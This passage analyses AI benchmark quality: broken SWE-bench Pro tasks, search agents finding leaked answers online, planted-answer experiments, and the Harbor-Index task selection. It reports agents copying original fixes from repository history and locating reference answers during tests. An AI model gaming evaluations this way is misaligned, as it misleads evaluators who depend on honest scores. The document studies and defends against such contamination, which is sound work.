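When OpenAI recommended Pro, its contamination probe had found fewer and milder leaks there than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a new audit in which software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

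The true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is close to OpenAI's result if we exclude tasks with overly lenient tests, which make up 9.4% of the set by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the agents'. That leaves 23 to 25% of tasks that could wrongly fail a good patch. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions ask for one space but the test expects two.

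If agents always failed that 23 to 25%, no score could exceed 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of those tasks. It might have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fixes. An agent could also find some answers in the test environment. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied fixes from a project's stored history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, altered the official environment to prevent such copying.

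Replacing Pro also changed the ranking. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Pro. When a different test replaced Pro, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified and now advises against it, but SWE-bench's site still hosts a leaderboard for it. Epoch AI labels the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that some correct solutions might fail SWE-bench Pro's tests, and hoped for graders that could recognise any valid solution. The independent auditor on LessWrong posted the faults to Pro's public repository and reported getting no reply.

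### Private and regularly renewed test sets

Private tasks are much less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check them for faults. Pro's held-out tasks mirror the public ones. If the held-out set has the same share of broken tasks, about 250 of its 858 are faulty, and only Scale AI can check. The tasks also aren't fully private, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends them to that developer.

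Outsiders have even less information when a developer reports results from its own private benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.4 scored 68.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI's announcement didn't explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks, and gave no scores for other companies' models. Readers can't tell whether the gain came from broader skill, a few similar tasks or tests that suit OpenAI's models.

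Regularly renewed sets stay public but use recent issues. SWE-rebench, the source of Chen and colleagues' 110 newer tasks, collects its tasks automatically. Using recent issues prevents memorization of specific tasks only in models trained before the issues appeared, so the test can be less contaminated for an older model than for a newer one. Each new batch also has a different mix of tasks, and with 110 tasks, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%. Careful checking is also hard to sustain, because at Verified's rate of ten reviews per accepted task, each batch of 110 tasks would take about 1,100 reviews.

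New issues can also come from familiar code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes another renewed set, which includes 85 tasks from Matplotlib, 57 from Pylint and 39 from Sphinx. All three repositories are also in Verified. A renewed set needs a limit on the number of tasks from each repository as much as a fixed one does.

Makers of private sets could let independent engineers inspect a random sample, and could publish tasks when they retire them. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with a record of its audits and leakage checks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's audits fall short of this because OpenAI published the overall results but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't exclude the tasks it judged broken and recalculate scores.

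## LiveBrowseComp and medical question sets: when search agents already know or can find the answer

A search agent that remembers a fact can skip much of the search, just as a coding agent that remembers a software fix can skip part of the work. Search agents can also find a test's answers on the web while they are taking it. Questions about recent events make it less likely that an agent remembers the answers, but they don't prevent it from finding the test's answers online.

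### How much do agents know before they search?

BrowseComp's questions are supposed to need a long search for a single answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six models with every tool switched off still answered between 20% and 45% of the questions in a subset of BrowseComp, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts succeeded. This doesn't prove that the questions had leaked, since a model could have learned the facts from ordinary articles.

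The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success fell to 6.2%, down from 26.1% with no tools. They conclude that agents often guess an answer first and use the search to confirm it. In the search logs, more than half of the queries built on information the model had produced itself rather than found.

The instructions may explain some of the fall, though. The researchers told models without tools to make their best guess, but in their standard instructions for search agents they asked for evidence from several sources. An agent that dropped a correct guess because it found no support was arguably following those instructions.

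### Building 335 questions from recent events

LiveBrowseComp, released in May 2026, contains questions about facts that are probably too recent and too obscure for a model to have learned in training. Its makers took events from six public databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They kept only events from the previous 90 days and excluded those that were widely reported or whose answers might still change, such as a film's total box-office takings.

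Annotators then wrote questions that needed several steps and at least one recent fact. In one question, the agent has to name an eight-minute film from March 2026. The clues include a production company named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero, and an artist who directed the film and played the lead.

Three people followed the evidence for each question and checked for other valid answers, using candidates from eight attempts by each of four models. Three people also tried to solve each question, and the team discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Finally, reviewers discarded the question if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones. Without tools, all the models scored below 2% on the finished set.

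### How far did scores fall?

A separate group of annotators attempted questions from both LiveBrowseComp and BrowseComp to compare their difficulty. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. If they attempted 100 questions from each set, the true rates could still differ by more than 10 points in either direction.

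Eleven models, all with the same search tools, averaged 64% on BrowseComp and 36% on LiveBrowseComp. The LiveBrowseComp abstract reports drops of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the paper's table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8. The table below covers the six models with published no-tools BrowseComp scores. In the no-tools column, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, while the scores with search are averages over four attempts.

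| Model | BrowseComp, no tools | BrowseComp, with search | LiveBrowseComp, with search | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

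The paper attributes the fall in scores to the loss of remembered knowledge. If models had mainly been recalling complete answers, MiniMax M2.5's score should have fallen much further than Kimi K2.5's, because it could answer more than twice as many questions without tools, but it fell only 2.3 points further. Kimi K2.5's score also fell by more than the share of questions it could answer without tools.

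Partial knowledge could account for the rest, since knowing roughly where to look makes a search easier. But new and obscure pages may also be harder to find through the one search service that all the agents used. The wording of the questions could matter too, since BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp had different writers. *Test of Time*, by Zhang, Dev and colleagues, found that whether scores drop on material from after a model's training depends heavily on how the questions are written.

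According to the paper, BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance, but most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the rankings of the other ten models on the two sets have a correlation of about 0.92.

### Recent events determine the topics

DeepResearch Bench and WideSearch chose topics first and then found tasks for them. In LiveBrowseComp, the number of questions per topic instead depends on how many events passed the filters. The news database alone shrank from 459,000 articles to about 1,000. Football dominated the sports database, so the team added 1.5 points to the selection score of matches in every other sport. A match needed 1.5 points to qualify, so the bonus was enough on its own.

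A topic with few new events, such as medieval history or tax law, may get hardly any questions, however important it is to users. Combining a recent clue with older facts helps a little. For example, one question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and ends with another from 2020. But a team that wanted 20 questions on such a topic would have to find new sources, wait for more events or loosen the filters.

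As with regularly renewed software tests, newer models may have trained on text about the events. The questions are also on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where a search agent could find them.

### Three levels of search-time contamination

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. For about 3% of questions in three widely used question sets, their agents found a copy of the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

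Looking only for Hugging Face pages misses answers on exam sites and forums, and a dataset's page may not show the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three levels of contamination. Suppose an exam question describes a farmer with a fever and asks for the diagnosis.

| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
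|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to the test, such as a link to a page of exam flashcards | Software compares web addresses with a list of dataset names, exam sites and similar patterns |
| Question context | A page with the farmer's case in the same words, but no answer | Software divides the length of the longest passage shared word for word by the length of the question |
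| Explicit answer | A page with both the case and the correct diagnosis | A language model checks that the page has the exact question paired with the correct answer |

The first level is a weak signal because its patterns include all of GitHub and the word "test", which could match an ordinary page about blood tests. The third level is much more reliable. On 160 questions that people also labelled, the language model found 83% of the exposed answers with no false positives, so it probably undercounts leaks slightly.

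### Six medical question sets

Wang and colleagues chose medical questions because exam sites and forums copy them widely. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full search logs they could read. HLE in the table is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They used 149 of its biology and chemistry questions.

| Question set | Questions | Any sign of a leak | Answer exposed | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy with no sign of a leak |
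|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| HLE | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

In MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page with the answer for 507 questions, or nearly a quarter. It answered about 95% of these correctly. Its accuracy was 90.2% on the 183 questions it had also come across without the answer, and 97.5% on the other 324.

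The paper's headline result is that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure comes from HLE, where accuracy was 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on those with no sign of a leak. But the agent saw the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the agent had come across a suspicious web address or the question's own text. With so few questions, the rest of the gap could easily be due to chance.

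### Why exposed and unexposed questions are hard to compare

Wang and colleagues assume that the groups of questions they compare are equally difficult, but the groups may differ. An agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to find a leaked page. The exposed questions would then be harder than average, and the comparison would understate the inflation. On the other hand, websites may copy well-known questions more often, and a model may already have learned the answers to those. The comparison would then overstate the inflation.

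The results for MedMCQA and MedQA suggest that difficulty matters, because the agent did better on questions with no sign of a leak. Its lowest accuracy on MedMCQA, 61.7%, was on questions where it found the question's text but not the answer. It was probably still searching on these questions because it was stuck, since seeing the question again is unlikely to have made it worse.

The effect of the MedMCQA leaks therefore depends on how well the agent would have done without them. If it would have answered 90.2% of the exposed questions correctly, matching its accuracy on questions with no sign of a leak, the leaks added about 1 point to its overall score. If it would have answered 72.5% correctly, matching its accuracy on the whole set without web search, they added about 5 points.

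Comparing an agent's answers before and after a leak doesn't fully solve this problem. In MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time before it saw a leaked answer and 79% afterwards. The 19% understates what the agent could do, because the researchers counted it as wrong if it hadn't yet given an answer.

A high leak rate can also have very little effect on an agent's score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

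The most direct check is to rerun the same question without the leak. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, after improved software flagged 11 answers from a team of agents as unintended solutions. With the leaks blocked, the agents still got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. That takes less work, but it can overcorrect, because the agent might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

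### AcquaBench: planting right and wrong answers

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) test each AcquaBench question under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets the normal sources. In the second, one source also includes a sentence with the correct answer. In the third, that sentence has a wrong answer of a similar type instead. The question, model and scoring stay the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

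One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film. With the normal sources, the model listed three wrong names. When the added sentence named Alain Robbe-Grillet, the model answered correctly, and when it named someone else, the model gave that name.

The main experiment uses 135 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model attempted every question with each of four versions of the search tool.

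| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Scores were 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so the models were responding to the answer itself, not just to an extra sentence. The inflation is the gain over the normal sources, which was 11 to 18 points. The gap between correct and wrong answers is larger because the wrong answers also lowered scores.

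The leak also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5 points higher than the smaller one with the normal sources, but the two scored almost the same when both could see the answers. A leak can therefore be unfair to the better model even when both models are equally exposed, because the better model has fewer wrong answers to correct.

In a smaller experiment with 36 questions, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources. One gave only a code for the person to whom a film was dedicated, and the other identified the person behind the code. The two models tested still scored 12 and 15 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. A detector that looked for the question and answer in a single source had worked well in the main experiment, but here it did worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues' check for explicit answers could similarly miss a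 leak if one page listed the questions and another had a numbered answer key.

AcquaBench doesn't show how often real leaks occur or how much they inflate real scores. Its models are small and old, the questions mostly have short answers, and each agent searches a small collection in which the planted sentence is easy to find.

### Do distinct topics limit the damage?

Giving every task a different topic reduces the harm from a leak that reveals a single answer. In a set of 100 tasks, a forum post with one answer can raise the score by at most one point if the tasks are all distinct, but by up to five if four other tasks are near-duplicates of the one it answers.

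Varied tasks don't help against a file of all the answers, which could raise an agent's score to 100%. But the agent still has to find the file, and agents normally start each task afresh, so one that finds it during one task may not look for it during the next. This may be why Han and colleagues saw agents find such a file on only about 3% of questions, although a single dataset page can hold the answers to all of them.

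An agent can also receive leaked test material without searching for it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and used software to inspect the logs from several of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, they found eight cases where an agent had located the reference answer online. They also found that an agent supplied with TAU-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, had real test tasks among the worked examples in its instructions, so they discarded its results. Writing the test tasks on different topics would not have prevented this leak, because the agent received those examples every time it ran.

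Tasks on separate topics can still share a source. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, encountered no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA and found contamination in 65 or 78 of them (the paper gives both figures). Each PubMedQA question comes from its own PubMed article, but the agent could search the whole collection. Some of these cases may not deserve to count as cheating, since a good researcher would also find the article that answers the question.

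It would therefore make sense to record both the source and the topic of each task in a hand-curated set. A set drawn from one public exam archive is exposed to contamination even if it covers 20 topics.

### What defences cost

Blocking known sites is the easiest defence, but the blocklist is never complete. Anthropic had to update its blocklist after an improved version of its software found leaks that the first version had missed. Blocking a large site such as GitHub also removes pages that an agent might legitimately need.

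A fixed document collection gives every agent the same pages and lets the evaluator remove leaks in advance. BrowseComp-Plus, the subset used in the experiment with missing evidence, uses one. However, someone has to collect and label the documents, and the test no longer measures how an agent handles the live web. A model can also still answer from memory. WideSearch's makers discarded questions that models could answer without tools, but that check has to be repeated for each new model.

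Recent questions need constant replacement. For LiveBrowseComp, three people had to work on each surviving question for up to 30 minutes without solving it. For 335 questions, that is up to about 500 hours, or $4,800 at the annotators' pay of $9.60 an hour. This estimate excludes writing the questions, the other checks and all the rejected questions. A new edition would need the same work.

Search logs can show whether a leak occurred, but evaluators can't always see them, because commercial research agents often return only a report and a list of pages. Reading full logs is also a lot of work, which is the reason CAISI gives in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* for searching its transcripts with an AI tool. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, found it useful to start with AI reviewers that flagged too much, then have people check what they flagged. Wang and colleagues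 spent $221 on having a language model judge their results, compared with $384 on running their main agent, so a thorough audit can add substantially to the cost of a test.

Evaluators disagree about whether to rely on instructions. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating clear rules in the task, which at least tells an agent what counts as cheating. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, don't accept such rules as proof that a result is uncontaminated, because that would depend on the agent obeying them. They add that a benchmark's makers can't certify it against search-time contamination, since the same tasks may be safe in one run and exposed in the next. They want each published score to include a record of the controls used in that run.

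Outside auditors could check such a record if they had access to the logs. But a log of a successful run contains both the question and its answer, so putting it on the public web could cause another leak. Giving auditors access on request would be safer.

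## Harbor-Index: choosing 82 tasks from 54 benchmarks

Some overlap between tasks shows up only in agents' results, and few people have results for many agents on many benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected such results on an unusual scale in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They also selected 82 tasks as a cheaper test called Harbor-Index.

The team adapted more than 80 benchmarks to run through one program, Harbor, and tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 of them. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness shared by all eight, and in its maker's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Each of the 16 configurations attempted every task three times, at a total cost of more than $300,000. The team sampled the larger benchmarks, taking 100 of WideSearch's 200 tasks and 10 of the 1,507 in CyberGym, a cybersecurity set.

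### From 6,627 tasks to 82

| Step | Who or what decided | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty filter | Results of three models | 1,311 |
| Quality audit | Gemini 3 Flash | 307 |
| Human review | 14 reviewers | Just over 110 |
| Panel selection | Three senior reviewers | 100 |
| Repair and final check | Senior reviewers, helped by a language model | 82 |

For the difficulty filter, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 18 attempts per task. A task stayed if at most six attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash then read each remaining task, its tests and a few recorded attempts to check that the tests followed from the instructions and that the difficulty came from the work itself rather than from a detail such as an unstated column order.

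These two steps accounted for about 97% of all removals, before any reviewer read a task. The 14 reviewers then applied the same two criteria, with at least one senior or two junior reviewers per task. The panel chose 100 tasks for their quality, difficulty and variety, and for what they revealed about the models. At least two senior reviewers re-examined each task, repaired faulty ones, and dropped those that stayed broken or became too easy.

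Variety was an explicit criterion only for the panel, which removed about ten tasks. The auditor's instructions also mention "under-rep fill-ins", which could have more successes than the filter normally allowed. These were presumably extra tasks from under-represented benchmarks, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many there were.

The final tasks come from 29 benchmarks, but the selection changed the mix of subjects. Software engineering tasks made up 28% of the original set and 38% of the final one. The final set includes no tasks from the benchmarks on finance, law, medical records or spreadsheets.

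### Hard tasks are often broken

The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken, even though Gemini had already screened them. One set of audio questions reached the agents without the audio. The grading for a question about long documents accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points". On several other tasks, all 16 configurations gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key, and the reviewers found that the agents were right.

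Selecting hard tasks concentrates faults like these. If 5% of the original 6,627 tasks had been impossible, all 331 would have passed the difficulty filter and made up a quarter of the 1,311 that remained. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reasoning, because agents failed the tasks its auditing software flagged more often than the rest. Removing those tasks raised the average score on all five agent benchmarks examined, by about 13 points in the largest case.

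Gemini was stricter than Claude Opus 4.7 on the 74 tasks that both audited. It accepted 16 of the 21 tasks that Opus accepted and none that Opus rejected. People still found many faults that Gemini had missed, so agreement between the two models was a poor guide to whether a task was sound.

The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with Codex, passed 23 of the 82 tasks in the final set (28.0%). Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code passed 17. The set is hard partly because 12 of the tasks involve making code faster, and an agent passes those only if it beats the best result recorded so far.

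Harbor-Index costs between $4 and $293 to run, depending on the configuration, whereas one pass through the original 6,627 tasks cost over $6,000 on average. But scores from only 82 tasks are less precise. The six-task gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is about 7 percentage points, and its standard error would also be about 7 points if their results were independent. When run in their makers' harnesses or Claude Code, the five weakest models passed between two and five tasks each, which is too few to rank them.

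### Measuring redundancy from results

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If there are $n$ systems, and system $i$ is $d_i$ places apart in the two rankings, the usual version for rankings without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 16 systems lowers it only from 1 to 0.997.

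In 52 of the 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues looked for the tasks whose results best matched the benchmark's average score. They then ranked the 16 configurations on those tasks alone. The other two benchmarks had fewer than ten tasks.

| Tasks used from each benchmark | Mean correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.953 |

A correlation of 0.923 among 16 systems means that a system's rank typically shifts by just under two places. Three tasks can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but they may not show which of two similar agents is better.

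Shi and colleagues also compared whole benchmarks, using principal components. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the 54 scores that explains the most variation between configurations. It explained 67%, which suggests that configurations good at one benchmark are usually good at most others. The second component, which explains as much as possible of the remaining variation, accounted for 10% of the total and separated Terminus-2 from the makers' own harnesses.

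For individual tasks, the first component explained only 32%. Shi and colleagues conclude that averaging tasks into benchmark scores hides real differences between the tasks. Some of the extra variation must also be noise, because a score from three attempts at one task is much less reliable than an average over a hundred tasks.

Noise can also make a benchmark look unique. The team picked benchmarks one at a time, always taking the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. But those 12 include the three smallest benchmarks in the study, with five, eight and ten tasks, whose scores are the most affected by luck.

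Another of the 12, ResearchCodeBench, may stand out because of its software. GPT-5.4 scored 0.6% on it with Terminus-2 and 86.6% with Codex, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero to 83.3%. Much of the information it adds to the other benchmarks is probably about which harness works with it.

This analysis didn't determine the final selection. Only five of the 12 benchmarks have any tasks in Harbor-Index, and they supply ten of the 82.

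### WideSearch: 18 topics, one ranking

With three tasks, WideSearch had the highest correlation, 0.99, which is about what two rankings would have if they differed by four swaps of adjacent entries. A single WideSearch task gave 0.96. Its tasks span 18 topics but share one procedure, and changing the topic from concerts to universities evidently has little effect on which agents do better.

The scoring may also help. Harbor appears to give partial credit for WideSearch tables, so one task can yield a different score for each of the 16 configurations. A pass-or-fail task with three attempts has only four possible scores, so many configurations will be tied.

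The topics can still be useful despite this result. If every agent found transportation tables harder than film tables, the ranking would stay the same, but someone planning to use an agent for transport research would want to know about the difference.

CyberGym had the lowest correlation, 0.75, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its varied tasks. But its full ranking is based on only ten tasks. Three of them could produce a different ranking from the other seven because they test different skills or because the results are noisy, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

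### Formula tasks and data-cleaning tasks

Microsoft's spreadsheet agent is also expensive to test. A full test took about four hours and cost about $1,000, and the agent's developers want to compare many versions that differ in their model, instructions or tools. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill et al., 2026) explains that a small set of tasks can substitute for a large one when a few underlying abilities determine most results and many tasks depend on the same ability.

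Suppose a benchmark has 60 formula tasks and 40 data-cleaning tasks. An agent that can write formulas passes all 60 formula tasks, and one that can clean data passes all 40 data-cleaning tasks.

| Agent | One formula task | One cleaning task | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| B | Pass | Fail | 60% |
| C | Fail | Pass | 40% |
| D | Fail | Fail | 0% |

One formula task and one cleaning task are enough to recover every score, if the formula task counts for 60 points and the cleaning task for 40. Two formula tasks would leave A tied with B and C tied with D. Choosing two tasks at random gives one of each kind only 48% of the time.

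Now suppose the developers have results only for A and D. Either task predicts both scores perfectly, so past results give no reason to include both kinds. If the next version of the agent writes formulas well but can no longer clean data, a test with only formula tasks would predict 100% instead of 60%. The developers could see from the categories, but not from the past results, that the test has no data-cleaning tasks.

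Vasilescu and colleagues built this idea into their method, which adds tasks one at a time according to how well they predict the full score. When several candidates predict it almost equally well, the method picks the one that most broadens coverage of a taxonomy of spreadsheet work. The taxonomy includes task type, table size and instruction clarity.

### Would the same tasks rank new agents?

Shi and colleagues chose their three tasks using the same 16 configurations on which they tested them. By a rough calculation, even if 100 tasks gave purely random scores, the best three would together have a correlation of about 0.75 with the true ranking, because there are only 16 systems to match. The observed 0.923 is well above that, so the redundancy is real, but the correlation would probably be lower for new agents.

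The 16 configurations also include only eight models, each used twice. The models range from the small GPT-5 nano to the best of their time, which makes their broad ranking easy to recover.

When the team hid half of the benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. This supports the idea of redundancy between benchmarks. However, the prediction could use the same model's scores in the other harness, which wouldn't be available for a new model. The study also didn't repeat the three-task ranking on hidden scores.

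A stricter check is to choose the tasks using the results of all agents but one, then test the chosen tasks on the remaining agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) did this for four sets of tasks in which agents operate a computer. It looked for the smallest subset that consistently preserved the ranking.

| Benchmark | Tasks needed | All tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 50 | 295 | 17% |
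| CUA-World | 26 | 143 | 18% |
| MyPCBench | 38 | 184 | 21% |
| OSWorld2 | 52 | 63 | 83% |

The numbers aren't directly comparable with Harbor's, because the selection methods differ, but they are much larger than three. The MyPCBench result also shows that tasks can differ from one another and still be redundant for ranking agents. Reviewers had checked that none of MyPCBench's 184 tasks was a near-duplicate, yet about a fifth of them were enough to rank the agents.

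Predicting the scores of later agents is harder than predicting those of contemporary ones. Vasilescu and colleagues measured how well ten selected tasks predicted the full scores of agent versions not used to select them. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Versions used for testing | Prediction alone | With the taxonomy as tie-breaker |
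|---|---|---|
| Random groups, very incomplete records | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Random groups, slightly fuller records | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Later versions, tasks chosen from all earlier history | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| Later versions, tasks chosen from recent history only | −1.24 | −0.28 |

Taking the taxonomy into account improved three of these four results, but none is good enough to replace a full test. With only the 715 tasks that every version had attempted, the tie-breaker improved predictions under all three ways of holding versions out. Broader coverage may therefore help a small set stay useful, although this second dataset had only 46 distinct versions.

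*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found across eight benchmarks that small sets of tasks predicted agents' rankings better than they predicted exact scores when the harness changed or newer agents arrived. Its preferred method, which keeps tasks with middling pass rates in past results, was much more stable than random or greedy selection. However, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites earlier work in which random selection remained hard to beat, particularly for systems absent from the past results.

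Tasks that about half the agents pass are the most useful for ranking agents. Harbor-Index instead keeps tasks that the best models usually failed, which leaves room to measure future progress but gives less information about how today's agents rank.

### What a ranking leaves out

All 16 configurations got identical scores on 731 of Harbor's 6,627 tasks. Those tasks add nothing to a ranking, so the team left them out of its task-level analysis. They could still be useful for judging whether an agent is safe or reliable.

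StrongReject, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, has the clearest example. On 78 of its 150 tasks, every configuration got the same score, presumably because they all refused. If a later model complied with one of those requests, its developers would want to know. But choosing tasks only to rank current agents would remove that task, as would filtering by difficulty. Harbor-Index has no StrongReject tasks.

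Tasks that every agent fails are similarly valuable if they aren't broken, because the first success on one can reveal a new ability.

A single ranking can also hide differences between kinds of work. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adapted 233 tasks from 22 benchmarks and sorted them into six groups by type of input and the steps required. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on single-step text tasks (99.2%), but GPT-6.1 Sol beat it on text tasks that needed several steps and tools, 71.3% to 65.0%. The groups average only 39 tasks, so a 6-point gap could easily be luck. But the first principal component in Harbor's data left a third of the variation between benchmarks unexplained, so some differences of this kind could be real.

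Liu and colleagues used a more lenient difficulty filter. They removed a single-step task only if one model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved it all three times. People then considered each source benchmark's categories when choosing tasks, so that no category would dominate. This is closer to a quota than anything in Harbor-Index's selection, but it depends on how well each source benchmark had categorized its tasks.

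Filtering can also remove a whole kind of behaviour from a benchmark. Before selecting the simulated workplaces that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for missing information. It removed them because there were few of them and they needed a person to respond. As a result, the finished benchmark can't detect an agent that never asks for a missing invoice, which would be a serious fault in an accountant.

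### The penalty for helping to choose the tasks

Harbor-Index's filter used three named models, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also appears in the final results. When Claude and GPT succeed in four of their 12 attempts at a task, the task stays only if Gemini succeeds in at most two of its six. In borderline cases like this, the filter selects for tasks that Gemini usually fails.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a general version of this for filters that keep questions few models can answer. If the vote and the final score use the same answers, a model that votes never scores higher on the surviving questions than it would have if an outsider had voted in its place. Gemini made fresh attempts at Harbor-Index, which should reduce the penalty, because some of its earlier failures will have been bad luck, but may not remove it. On BigCodeBench, a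 programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty carried over to answers the same models gave in a different prompt format.

Li found that when models from one line held half the votes, other models in that line also did slightly worse than they would have under a more mixed panel. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are successors to two of Harbor's filter models, while the six other new models are unrelated to the filter models. Models from the three companies behind the filter models still took the top three places, so any such bias didn't hide those companies' lead.

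The bias matters more for the order within the top three. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest of the eight models on the full collection but came third on Harbor-Index, with 13.4%. The drop is probably mostly because it was compared with newer models there, though the filter may have contributed.

The time limits could favour some models in the opposite way. Shi and colleagues typically set a task's limit at 1.2 times the fastest leading model's time. The six lowest-scoring models ran out of time in 37% of their attempts, compared with 19% for the top three. With another hour, a slower agent might have succeeded in some of the attempts that ran out of time.

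One way to look for filter bias is to compare models from the same families as the filter models with models from other families. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared 15 related models with three unrelated ones to check whether the filter had helped the related models. This kind of comparison can't distinguish bias from a real difference in ability. Repeating the selection with other filter models and checking whether the ranking changed would be more convincing.

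### Leaks inherited from public sources

Every task in Harbor-Index comes from an existing benchmark, so the answers aren't new, even though the tasks were carefully reviewed. Nine tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where models have reproduced details of the original fixes. Eight come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose answers agents have found online.

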